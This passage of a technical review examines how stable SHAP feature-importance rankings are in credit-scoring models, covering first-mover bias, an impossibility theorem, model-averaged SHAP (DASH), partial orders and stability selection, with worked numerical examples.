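1. Two strongly correlated features, such as the August and September bills, compete for an early split. They would reduce the errors by almost the same amount, so a small difference in the sampled borrowers decides between them.
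2. Suppose the September bill wins. The tree corrects part of the error that the bill can explain.
3. The next tree fits the errors that remain. Because the bills overlap, the August bill now has less left to explain too.
4. The September bill keeps a slight advantage in the remaining errors, so later trees choose it more often.
5. Over hundreds of trees, the September bill collects most of the splits and most of the SHAP importance. With another seed, the August bill might have done so.

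Only the fourth step is doubtful, because in a simple linear version of boosting, using a feature makes it less likely to be chosen in the next round. Suppose each round adds a little weight to whichever bill has the higher covariance with the remaining errors, and both bills have a variance of 1. Adding weight s to the September bill lowers its own covariance by s and the August bill's by only ρs, where ρ is the correlation between them. Two bills that started with equal covariance would therefore take turns being chosen.

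A small difference in the training data can still produce a large difference in the weights. Suppose the September and August bills have a correlation of 0.98, and their covariances start at 0.200 and 0.198. September's covariance stays higher until its weight reaches 0.10, when both covariances have fallen to 0.10. The two bills then share the remaining steps equally and end with weights of about 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of three to one from a 1% difference in covariance. With a correlation of 0.5, the weights would be 0.135 and 0.131.

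In this version, the final imbalance comes from the training rows and does not depend on which bill went first. Trees may behave differently, and Caraker and colleagues support their account with simulations. They generated data with groups of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9 within each group, and measured the share of each group's importance that went to its top feature. In a single boosted model, this share kept growing as they added trees. It stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results. In the linear calculation, the imbalance is greatest at the start, so something about trees, or about fitting noise in later rounds, must add to it.

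Another test is less convincing. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method, with an average rank correlation between runs of 0.938. The usual procedure of tuning 30 models and keeping the best gave 0.958. But the large model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), where first-mover bias should hardly matter. It predicted worse too, so the test did not compare equally good models.

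All these correlations are high because the groups in the simulation differ greatly in importance, which fixes most of the ranking in advance. On real data, the usual procedure scored 0.969 for Californian house prices but only 0.376 for breast tumour measurements, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Those runs used the same data each time but could end with different hyperparameters, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the seed.

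The same paper separates the effect of the data from that of the model. The researchers combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variance in feature importance. The choice of model accounted for 40.6% and the data for 37.6%, with the rest due to noise and interactions between model and data. The proportions will differ elsewhere, but they suggest that an experiment that changes only the seed, like Lin and Wang's, misses a large part of the instability a lender would see after retraining on new loans.

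### Faithful, stable and complete

Lenders might hope that a better importance measure would solve the problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
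- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

Importance here can be mean absolute SHAP or any other measure that gives each feature one number per model. The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a collinear group, the training procedure can produce one model in which j is more important than k and another in which k is more important.

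The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say j. Because it is stable, it also puts j first for the model in which k is more important. But a faithful ranking has to put k first for that model, so no ranking can have all three properties. The researchers also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

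A single ranking can't match two models that order the features differently, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that such models exist. The paper also shows when to expect them. If swapping the August and September bills would leave the overall pattern of bills and defaults unchanged, then swapping them inside any model gives a second model that predicts equally well and has the two importances reversed. If the training method also involves chance and treats the features alike, each order turns up half the time.

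A strong correlation between two credit features is not enough to make their order in the ranking random, because the features are rarely fully interchangeable. A more recent bill, for example, may be more informative than an older one. In the Taiwanese models, the September bill ranked between third and fifth every time, while the August bill did not make the top five on average.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often equally good models rank features differently, which the theorem doesn't specify. If a share q of the models ranks the August bill first, two models picked at random give opposite orders with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5, 18% when q is 0.9 and 2% when q is 0.99. The theorem applies in all three cases, but few lenders would worry about a 2% chance. In Lin and Wang's experiment, the credit limit ranked above the two-months-behind flag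 in 96 of 100 models, so two models picked at random would differ on the top feature roughly 8% of the time.

A validator who examines one deployed model can ignore the theorem, because a ranking of that model only needs to be faithful and complete. The conflict arises when a lender presents the same ranking both as a description of the deployed model and as a finding about models trained the same way. The theorem also does not apply to a deterministic procedure that can produce only one model, but such a procedure hides the problem if training on slightly different loans would have reversed the order. The other way to avoid the conflict is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over many models, which brings interchangeable features close to a tie.

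### How lopsided, and how common

The paper also estimates how much the importance of two interchangeable features can differ in a boosted model. If their correlation is ρ, the feature chosen first should have 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. The argument is that once the model has used the first feature, only a share 1 − ρ² of the second's variance is new information. At a correlation of 0.9 this share is 0.19, so the two features divide 100 splits in the ratio 1 to 0.19, or about 84 to 16.

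This calculation relies on the strong assumptions that importance is proportional to the number of splits, the trees are shallow, and the first feature captures everything the two features share. It also treats the first feature as being as useful in later rounds as in the first, even though the model has already used much of its information.

The researchers compared the formula with the split counts of actual XGBoost models, each with 100 trees, trained on simulated data:

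| Correlation | Formula | 1 test deep | 3 tests deep | 6 tests deep | 10 tests deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of more than five, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5. Correlation made hardly any difference for trees three tests deep. For the deepest trees, the ratio was above two even at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula predicts a ratio near one. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction and offer a corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²), with α fitted to the measurements. With an α of 0.6, it gives 1.95 for a correlation of 0.9, close to the result for the shallowest trees. The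 original formula may differ from the measurements partly because its derivation assumes small steps, whereas the experiment applied each tree's full correction.

The ratio also depends on the type of model. In a random forest, which averages independently trained trees, the two features should become equally important as the number of trees grows, according to the paper. None of this affects the impossibility theorem, which requires only that the features' order reverse, however small the difference in importance.

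The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature importance in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because they estimate that the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at the 10% threshold they used. The meaning of the 68% figure depends on what counts as unstable. The paper's introduction describes a change in the most important feature, while its abstract refers more generally to unstable attributions. If one unreliable pair of features were enough, a high figure would be unsurprising, because a dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs. The survey is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but 68% is not the chance that a given credit model's main features will change order.

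### Rare defaults and later years

The small share of defaulters in most credit data is another source of instability. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) studied British residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They created datasets with progressively smaller shares of defaults and measured the stability of SHAP and of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Both became less stable as defaults became rarer, and results were similar on two public credit datasets.

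Importance rankings are less stable when defaults are rare, probably because the model has fewer defaulters to learn from. Among 10,000 loans, a default rate of 20% gives 2,000 defaulters and a rate of 1% gives 100. With 100 defaulters, the sampling error in their average bill is about 4.5 times as large, so chance more often determines which of two similar bill variables appears more useful. Rankings from a mortgage portfolio with far fewer defaults than the Taiwanese dataset could therefore be much less stable than Lin and Wang's.

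*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended this research to four public datasets and to other models, including logistic regression and neural networks. It focused on models that learn from the cost of each mistake, so that wrongly approving a large loan counts for more than wrongly approving a small one. According to Lin and Wang's summary, SHAP values again became substantially less consistent as the imbalance grew.

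Retraining on later data can combine several of these changes. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) trained a new XGBoost model for each year of a lending dataset covering 2015 to 2024, always using all the earlier years. The data appear to be simulated, with a recession in 2020 and 2021. Kendall's tau between the rankings from consecutive years ranged from 0.758 to 0.912, which means that between 4% and 12% of feature pairs changed order. Each year, either nine or all ten of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. In the downturn, income and employment status became more important and the credit score became less important.

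Some changes in rank may be desirable, since a model should respond if unemployment starts to predict default better. But a lender can't tell from rank changes alone whether the economy has shifted or training has arbitrarily favored one of several similar features. To find out, the lender could train several models on each year's data and check whether rankings differ more between years than within a year. John's figures may understate how much rankings would change with entirely new data, because consecutive models shared most of their training loans.

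Tiwari (2026) reports much greater stability over time in *CredWise*, with a correlation of 0.9959 between the 2017 and 2018 rankings on Lending Club loans. But Tiwari used the same model for both years, trained on loans from 2007 to 2016, and changed only the applicants whose predictions were explained.

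## Averaging SHAP values across several models

When retraining shifts importance among similar features, an obvious response is to train several models and average their SHAP values. Researchers do this in two ways. Both are called model-averaged SHAP, but they can give very different numbers.

### Two averages

Suppose a researcher has M models and n applicants. The first method averages each applicant's SHAP values across the models with their signs kept. For feature j and applicant k, this signed average is

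φ̄ⱼₖ = [φⱼₖ(1) + φⱼₖ(2) + … + φⱼₖ(M)] / M

where φⱼₖ(m) is the SHAP value under model m. The feature's importance is then the mean of |φ̄ⱼₖ| over the applicants. The second method starts with each model's mean absolute SHAP for the feature, Iⱼ(m), and averages those:

[Iⱼ(1) + Iⱼ(2) + … + Iⱼ(M)] / M

If the M models all use the same background data, the signed averages of their SHAP values are the SHAP values of a single model whose log-odds score is the average of theirs. This holds because, for any set S of known features, the single model's v(S) is the average of the M models' v(S), and the Shapley formula only subtracts, weights and adds values of v. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) credit this result to Shaikhina and others, who explained groups of models by explaining their average.

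The result of averaging depends on whether it is done on the log-odds or the probability scale. If two models give an applicant log-odds of −3 and −1, the average is −2, which is a risk of 11.9%. The average of their two probabilities, 4.7% and 26.9%, is 15.8%. A lender whose ensemble averages probabilities therefore has to average SHAP values on the probability scale too.

The second method takes absolute values before averaging across models, so a positive value in one model can't cancel a negative one in another. Its result is never smaller than the first method's, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The two results are equal only if no applicant has a positive value in one model and a negative value in another. The second method averages summaries of models, so it also doesn't explain any single model, and there may be no sensible model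 with the averaged summary.

### Two features that are almost the same

In this example, two standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly identical for every applicant. Each has a mean absolute value of about 0.80. Model A uses only x₁ and model B uses only x₂, each with a coefficient of 1. Models C and D make almost the same predictions as A and B, but each gives x₁ and x₂ coefficients of opposite sign.

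| Model | Score | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | x₂ | 0 | 0.80 |
| A and B, either method | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| D | 2x₂ − x₁ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| C and D, signed average | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C and D, average of mean absolutes | | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The two methods agree for A and B because neither model has a negative weight. The result of 0.40 each is correct for a model that scores applicants by (x₁ + x₂)/2, but wrong for both A and B.

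For C and D, the second method gives each feature three times the importance that the first method does. A linear model with an importance of 1.20 for each feature would need weights of +1.5 or −1.5, so its score would be about 3x₁, −3x₁ or 0. But all four models in the table predict roughly x₁.

A reader of a credit paper therefore needs to know whether it averages absolute or signed SHAP values and, if some runs leave a feature out, whether those runs count as zeros. Caraker and colleagues use the name DASH ("diversified aggregation of SHAP") for both averages. They average each model's mean absolute SHAP in their paper on the impossibility theorem and the signed values in their paper on first-mover bias.

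### The DASH procedure

Averaging works because chance differences between separately trained models partly cancel. If a feature's importance varies between models with standard deviation σ, the average over M independent models has standard deviation σ/√M, so averaging 25 models cuts it to a fifth. Caraker and colleagues claim that no unbiased method can do better. This holds if the importances are normally distributed, which is a good fit for most of their boosted models, but not in general. They suggest using the median when a few models may be very inaccurate. With normally distributed importances, the median needs about 57% more models than the mean for the same precision.

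The full DASH procedure, from the first-mover paper, has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with different seeds and randomly drawn hyperparameters. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features, so a tree often has to use the August bill because the September bill is unavailable.
2. Keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one on validation data. For real datasets, the tolerance is 5% of the best score.
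3. Start with the best model and keep adding the one that differs most from those already chosen in how it uses the features, up to a maximum of 30.
4. Compute SHAP values for each chosen model on cases that played no part in training, and average them with their signs.
5. Flag the features whose SHAP values vary most between models.

The last step uses a Feature Stability Index. To compute it, the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values across models is found for each applicant, averaged over applicants, and divided by the feature's importance in the averaged explanation. Despite the name, a high value means instability. For models A and B, an applicant's SHAP values for the first feature are x₁ and 0, so their standard deviation is |x₁|/2. The average of this over applicants is 0.40, and the feature's importance is also 0.40, so the index is 1. For C and D it is 3.

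Because the index divides by importance, it is also high for features that hardly matter. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, Caraker and colleagues found an average index of 1.64 for useless features and 0.42 for useful ones. Ranking the features by the index almost exactly reversed their true order of importance. A high index therefore suggests collinearity only when the feature is also important. The accompanying plot shows both the index and importance, but its dividing lines are at the medians, so about half the features are classed as unstable in any dataset.

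### DASH against plain averaging

A simpler option is to train 30 models with the same hyperparameters and different seeds, and average their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues compared this with DASH and with the usual practice of tuning 30 models and explaining the best one. They ran each procedure 50 times. Stability is again the average rank correlation between runs.

| Data | Best single model | 30 seeds averaged | DASH |
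|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Californian house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging separately trained models, which even the simplest method does. DASH adds a clear further gain in three of the five rows, but its diversity step probably contributes little to that gain. When the researchers picked 30 models at random from those that passed the accuracy filter, stability was 0.919 on the tumour data and 0.968 on the superconductor data, about the same as with DASH. The gain seems to come from the variety in the hyperparameters and the restriction on features. None of these datasets is about credit.

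The real-data runs never changed the training data, so they don't show how stable the averages would be with new cases. Simulations that varied the data and model seeds separately provide some evidence. In them, compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the choice of model by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%.

The second figure should concern a lender. In the earlier linear calculation, a 1% difference in covariance gave the September bill three times the weight of the August bill. Models trained on the same loans would all share this imbalance, so averaging a thousand of them would give a very stable three-to-one ratio, even though another sample of loans might reverse it. Training each model on its own bootstrap sample reveals some of this uncertainty, but those samples all come from the same loans.

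Averaging can also increase the importance assigned to a feature that does not affect the outcome. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, and included a second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first but no effect on the outcome. The second feature received 6.8% of the total importance in the best single model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share with DASH was 17.3%. Similar averages for two features are therefore poor evidence that both affect the outcome.

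### Testing a difference, and choosing the number of models

Averages always differ a little, so a researcher needs a way to decide whether one feature really ranks above another. Caraker and colleagues propose a Z-test for each pair. For each of M models, subtract one feature's mean absolute SHAP from the other's. Then calculate

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If Z is below 1.96, report the two features as tied.

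Suppose five models give differences of 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.02 between the September and August bills. The average is 0.012, s is 0.026, and Z is 1.04, which is below the threshold of 1.96, so the bills are tied. That threshold is too lenient for only five models. If the bills were truly equal, Z would exceed it about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The usual small-sample correction would raise the threshold to 2.78.

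A high Z is easy to misread because Z grows with the number of models. By Caraker and colleagues' own formula, the chance that a single model reverses a pair's average order is Φ(−Z/√M), where M is the number of models and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, that chance is 35%, even though the average order is well established. Caraker and colleagues write that the order flips no more than about 2.5% of the time if Z is at least 1.96, but 2.5% is roughly the chance that another average of 25 models would reverse the order.

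The same reasoning gives the number of models needed. Let Δ be the true average difference in importance and σ its standard deviation between models. An average over M models gets the order wrong with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). To keep this at or below 5%, Δ√M/σ has to be at least 1.645, so

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

In the example with the two bills, the formula gives 13 models. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a difference measured with only five models. If the true difference were half as large, the lender would need about 50. For the least stable pair in the breast tumour data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, the formula gives about 120. If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them, so a tie is the right answer.

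### Three credit datasets

Caraker and colleagues tried their workflow on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans with 20 features. A quick check of one model's split counts flagged two features, the applicant's job type and whether the applicant had a telephone. In five retrained models, Z was 0.64 and the flip rate was 40%, so two models must have disagreed with the other three. The researchers report a flip rate of 0% after averaging 25 models.

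That flip rate of zero is hard to interpret. With a Z of 0.64 from five models, the formula gives 34 as the number of models needed and predicts a flip rate of about 8% with 25. Measuring the rate directly requires comparing several separate averages of 25 models each. The paper doesn't report how many it compared, and a single average would show no flips whatever the true rate.

The pair also matters little for the explanation, since neither feature is among the four most important. Those are checking account status (0.87), loan duration (0.44), loan amount (0.43) and loan purpose (0.35). The order of duration and amount looks much less certain, but the case study gives no Z for it.

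The second case is the Taiwanese credit card file, cut to 10,000 accounts. It has 29 pairs of features with correlations above 0.5, and the most strongly correlated bills have a correlation of 0.95. With 25 models, the average flip rate across correlated pairs was 4%, but one pair, the May and April bills, still flipped 16% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that very strong correlation calls for more models. However, 16% is exactly four out of 25, so it may be the share of single models that disagreed with the majority. If so, it shows how unstable the individual models are but doesn't show how much averaging helped.

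On 32,581 Lending Club loans, the workflow found no unstable pairs. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. Z was above 36 for all three correlated pairs, so their order was not in doubt. This is the most useful of the three cases for a lender, because it shows on real loans that strongly correlated features can keep a stable order. A lender can check whether they do by retraining a handful of models, which takes little compute.

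A simulation with ten separate trials gives better evidence that averaging reduces flips in feature order. At a correlation of 0.9, similar features changed order in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and 3.7% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Recomputing one model's SHAP values on resampled cases left the rate at 18.8%, because the model was not retrained.

### Explaining one large ensemble

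According to Caraker and colleagues, Paillard and others (2025) recommend computing SHAP values for a single large ensemble instead of combining explanations from several models. Caraker and colleagues disagree, partly over what counts as an ensemble. If the ensemble averages the log-odds scores of separately trained models, the two approaches are identical because, by linearity, the ensemble's SHAP values are the signed averages of the individual models' SHAP values.

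Caraker and colleagues tested a single boosted model with 2,000 trees. Its stability on the simulated data was 0.956, against 0.977 for averages of separate models. Although a boosted model is an ensemble of trees, its trees depend on one another, so averaging over them doesn't remove first-mover bias. The result is a good reason not to expect stability from a bigger boosted model, but it isn't evidence against explaining an average of 30 separate models.

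### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues propose a partial order of features instead of a complete ranking. For a given prediction, they first drop any feature that has a positive SHAP value in some good models and a negative one in others. They then rank one remaining feature above another only if it ranks higher in every good model, so some pairs have no ranking.

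They illustrate the idea with five neural networks trained on simulated data. The first two features play the same role in the true formula and have the same value in the case they explain, so neither should rank higher. Four networks rank the second feature above the first, and so does the average, with SHAP values of 4.65 for the second and 3.90 for the first. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest error, reverses the order. The partial order doesn't rank these two features against each other, but places both above the third. It drops the fourth feature, which has no effect on the outcome, because the sign of its SHAP value differs between networks.

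Every ranking in a partial order also holds when the same models are averaged. If a feature's SHAP value has the same sign in every model, the absolute value of its average equals the average of its absolute values. A feature with a larger absolute value than another in every model therefore also has a larger absolute value on average. Averaging adds rankings only for pairs of features on which the models disagree, and a lender has the least reason to trust these rankings.

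In all 100 of Lin and Wang's Taiwanese models, the credit limit and the two-months-behind flag have higher mean absolute SHAP values than the September bill and the two payment amounts, so a partial order would keep that ranking. It would leave the credit limit and the flag unranked against each other because four models rank the flag higher, just as it would if the models had split 50 to 50. This seems too strict. Reporting that 96 of the 100 models rank the credit limit above the flag would tell the reader more.

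Raising the tolerance for error also lets more models count as good, which makes unanimity harder to reach. Checking a hundred trained models can reveal a disagreement but can't prove that all good models agree. For some types of model, Laberge and colleagues can search a whole family. With random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least m of them, choosing m so that even the worst of these forests stays within the tolerance. The lowest SHAP value that any such forest gives a feature is the average of the m lowest values among the single trees, so they can find it by sorting the trees' values. They have similar methods for additive regression and kernel ridge regression, but none for boosted trees, so a lender using XGBoost would have to rely on a sample of models.

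### When the lender deploys one model

A lender that averages SHAP values across 25 models usually scores applicants with only one of them. Suppose that model is A, which uses only the first of the two nearly identical features. The average gives half of the importance to the second feature, even though changing that feature would not affect any of A's scores. The average therefore describes the deployed model incorrectly, and training more models won't fix this.

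Caraker and colleagues answer that DASH audits explanations and does not change the deployed model. They recommend recording the deployed model's own ranking next to the averaged one and reporting unstable features as a group. This is a sensible use because the two rankings together tell a validator more than either does alone. If two features have importances of (0.80, 0) in the deployed model and (0.40, 0.40) in the average, the validator learns that the current model relies on the first feature and that the next version might not.

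In their comment on German Credit, Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking as a basis for the reasons that American law requires lenders to give refused applicants. This is harder to defend, because each refusal comes from one model, which may never have used a feature that ranks high in the average.

The average describes the modelling procedure. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between a feature's importance to one trained model and its importance to a learning algorithm, which researchers estimate by retraining. The guide covers measures based on prediction error, but the distinction applies equally to mean absolute SHAP. It also points out that retrained models share much of their training data, so the differences between them understate the uncertainty, and that some methods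 correct for this. The Z-test does not. If only the seeds change, a high Z applies to models trained on this set of loans and may not hold for models trained on another.

Ewald and colleagues also describe methods that report the range or distribution of a feature's importance across equally good models. For A and B, each feature's importance ranges from 0 to 0.80. This range is more informative than an average of 0.40, which could also come from two models that each split the weight evenly.

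The lender could also deploy the ensemble itself. If the ensemble averages log-odds scores, the signed averages would then be the exact SHAP values of the model in use. The average of mean absolute values could still be far from the ensemble's own, as it was for C and D. Predictions might also improve. In the example with five neural networks, their average had an error of 0.42, while the individual networks ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. However, the lender would have to run, document and monitor 25 models instead of one, and retraining the ensemble on new loans could still change the order of the two bills.

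## How often a feature is selected, and what that shows

A researcher can repeat the modelling and count how often a feature appears, instead of averaging its SHAP values over many models. The resulting percentage is easy to read, but "selection frequency" can refer to three different counts, and the same feature can score 100% on one and 10% on another.

### Three counts with one name

In statistics, selection frequency usually means the share of runs on resampled data in which a selection method gives a feature a nonzero weight.

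Other researchers calculate the share of trained models in which a feature is among the top k by mean absolute SHAP. Here every feature stays in every model, and the researcher chooses k. In the 100 Taiwanese models in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the amount paid in August was among the top four features in 5 models, the top five in 51, the top six in 76 and the top eight in 99. Its frequency therefore rises from 5% to 99% when k is raised from four to eight.

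"Selection frequency" can also mean the share of a single model's tree splits that use a feature, which XGBoost's R package labels "Frequency". Each Taiwanese model has 100 trees with up to 31 splits each, or at most 3,100 splits. A feature used in 310 of 3,100 splits would have a frequency of 10%, even if every retrained model used it. Split counts also favour features with many distinct values. A tree can split borrowers by income repeatedly, but once it has separated those with a bankruptcy from the rest, the bankruptcy flag can't split either group further.

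Split counts describe one trained model, while the other two counts describe a modelling procedure. Only the count based on a selection method has a theory of its error rate.

### Stability selection

That theory comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*. Their method can use almost any selector, but the usual one is the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights. It minimises

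prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_p|)

where the β's are the weights of p features measured on the same scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.10, weights of 0.50, 0.12 and −0.08 become 0.40, 0.02 and 0, so the feature with the smallest weight drops out.

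A single lasso fit is unreliable because a slightly different sample can change the features it keeps, and because a good λ is hard to find. Stability selection repeats the fit:

1. Draw half of the loans at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half, lowering λ until it has kept q features, such as ten.
3. Repeat with new halves, typically 100 times.
4. For each feature, calculate the share of runs that kept it.
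5. Keep the features whose share is at least a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

In *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2018) instead use boosting to select features, and stop each run once the model contains q features.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes could no longer help predict vitamin production. A single lasso, with λ chosen by cross-validation, kept 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. Credit files normally have far more loans than features, so a lender would probably see a smaller improvement.

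### The bound on false selections

A false selection is a feature that passes the threshold although its true weight is zero when the other features are in the model. If V is the number of false selections, its expected value has the limit

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 100 features and ten kept per run, the limit is 1.25 false selections at a threshold of 0.9 and 5 at a threshold of 0.6. The argument for a threshold of 0.9 goes as follows:

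1. A run keeps 10 of the 100 features. If it treats all useless features alike and does no worse than guessing, it keeps any particular useless feature at most 10% of the time.
2. Two halves with no loans in common are independent, so both keep that feature at most 1% of the time.
3. A feature that appears in 90% of all runs is missing from 10%, so it must appear in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs.
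4. If a share averages 1%, it can reach 80% with a probability of at most 1/80, or 1.25%.
5. There are at most 100 useless features, so the expected number that pass is at most 1.25.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results change little between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9. The guarantee is four times weaker at 0.6, which is consistent with their finding because the guarantee describes the worst case.

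The two assumptions in the first step matter more. One is that the selector does better than guessing, which is nearly always true of a sensible selector. The other is that the useless features are exchangeable, which in practice means that each has the same chance of selection, as Hofner and colleagues explain. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this second assumption is stronger than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

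Credit features can easily break this assumption. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have a true weight of 1, and a third feature with no effect of its own is a blend of them, x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise. The lasso penalizes total weight, which is 2 if it uses x₁ and x₂. Using x₃ with a weight of 1.5 gives similar predictions with a smaller penalty, so the lasso will often keep the blend. Many of credit bureaus' summary variables are blends of other features. If the lasso kept two blends with no effect of their own in nearly every half-sample, those two alone would exceed the limit of 1.25.

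To address this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the randomised lasso, which varies each feature's penalty at random from run to run. The blend is then penalised more heavily in some runs, so it is selected less often. They prove that, with a high enough threshold, this version is very likely to exclude every useless feature under weaker conditions on the correlations than the ordinary lasso needs.

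The bound is also less helpful when there are few features. Limiting false selections to one at a threshold of 0.9 requires q to be at most √(0.8p). That allows 12 features per run from a file with 200 features, but only four from the Taiwanese file, which has 23. At most four of the Taiwanese features could then pass the threshold. Hofner and colleagues advise making q large enough to include all the useful features, but a credit-scoring model may well have more than four.

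### Using both halves

Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, run the selector on both halves of each random split instead of discarding one, so 50 splits give 100 runs. Their bound holds for any number of splits, even one. The original theorem strictly applies only to an average over every possible half-sample, and even a dataset of 15 loans has 6,435 half-samples of seven.

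The paired version doesn't require exchangeability or a selector that beats guessing, but it limits a different kind of error. Shah and Samworth count features that a single run on half the loans would keep with a probability of θ or less, where θ is usually q/p. The expected number of these features that pass the threshold π is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number that a single run keeps. With 100 features, ten kept per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is again 1.25, but it now applies to features that the selector rarely keeps, whether or not they help to predict default, so it doesn't cover a useless blend that the lasso keeps in 95% of runs.

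Hofner and colleagues reply that a feature selected so often is hard to think of as noise. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, because the blend carries information about default, but less so if a researcher wants to know which features have an effect once the others are in the model.

Shah and Samworth also derive tighter limits. One of them assumes that the share of splits in which both halves keep a rarely selected feature has a distribution with a single peak, which Hofner and colleagues say seems to hold in practice. For 100 features, the limits on expected errors are:

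| Threshold | 5 kept per run, worst case | 10 kept per run, worst case | 10 kept per run, single peak, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

Halving the number of features per run cuts the worst-case limit to a quarter, at the risk of missing useful features.

### The stability of a whole set

High frequencies for individual features don't guarantee a stable set. If ten features are each selected in 90% of runs, independently of one another, only about 35% of runs select all ten. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026), a paper on models of the time until an event, therefore treats the frequency of each feature and the stability of the whole set as separate quantities.

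Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures of set stability and found that none had all five of the properties they considered essential. One property is that the measure should reach its maximum only if every run selects the same set. Another is that random selection should have the same expected score however many features each run selects. They proposed a measure that has all five:

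stability = 1 − (average of s² over all d features) / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

Here k is the average number of features selected per run. For a feature with selection frequency f over M runs, s² is M/(M − 1) × f(1 − f), which is zero if every run selects the feature or none does. The measure is 1 if all runs select the same features, and its expected value is 0 if the runs select features at random.

Suppose four runs each select two of five features. All four select income, two add the August bill and two add the September bill. Each bill has an s² of 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.333 and the other three features have an s² of zero, so the average over all five is 0.133. Since k/d is 2/5 = 0.4, the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the stability is 1 − 0.133/0.24 = 0.44.

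Many papers use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either. In this example, it averages 0.56 across pairs of runs. The index does not correct for chance, so runs that picked 20 of 23 features at random would score 0.77 on average. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) reports almost the same score, 0.765, for lists of the 100 most important diagnosis codes by SHAP in boosted trees that predict opioid use disorder. Two such lists would typically share about 87 codes. That is impressive if the codes were chosen from thousands, but a lender that got the same score when selecting 20 of 23 features would have no evidence of stability.

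### Duplicates split the vote

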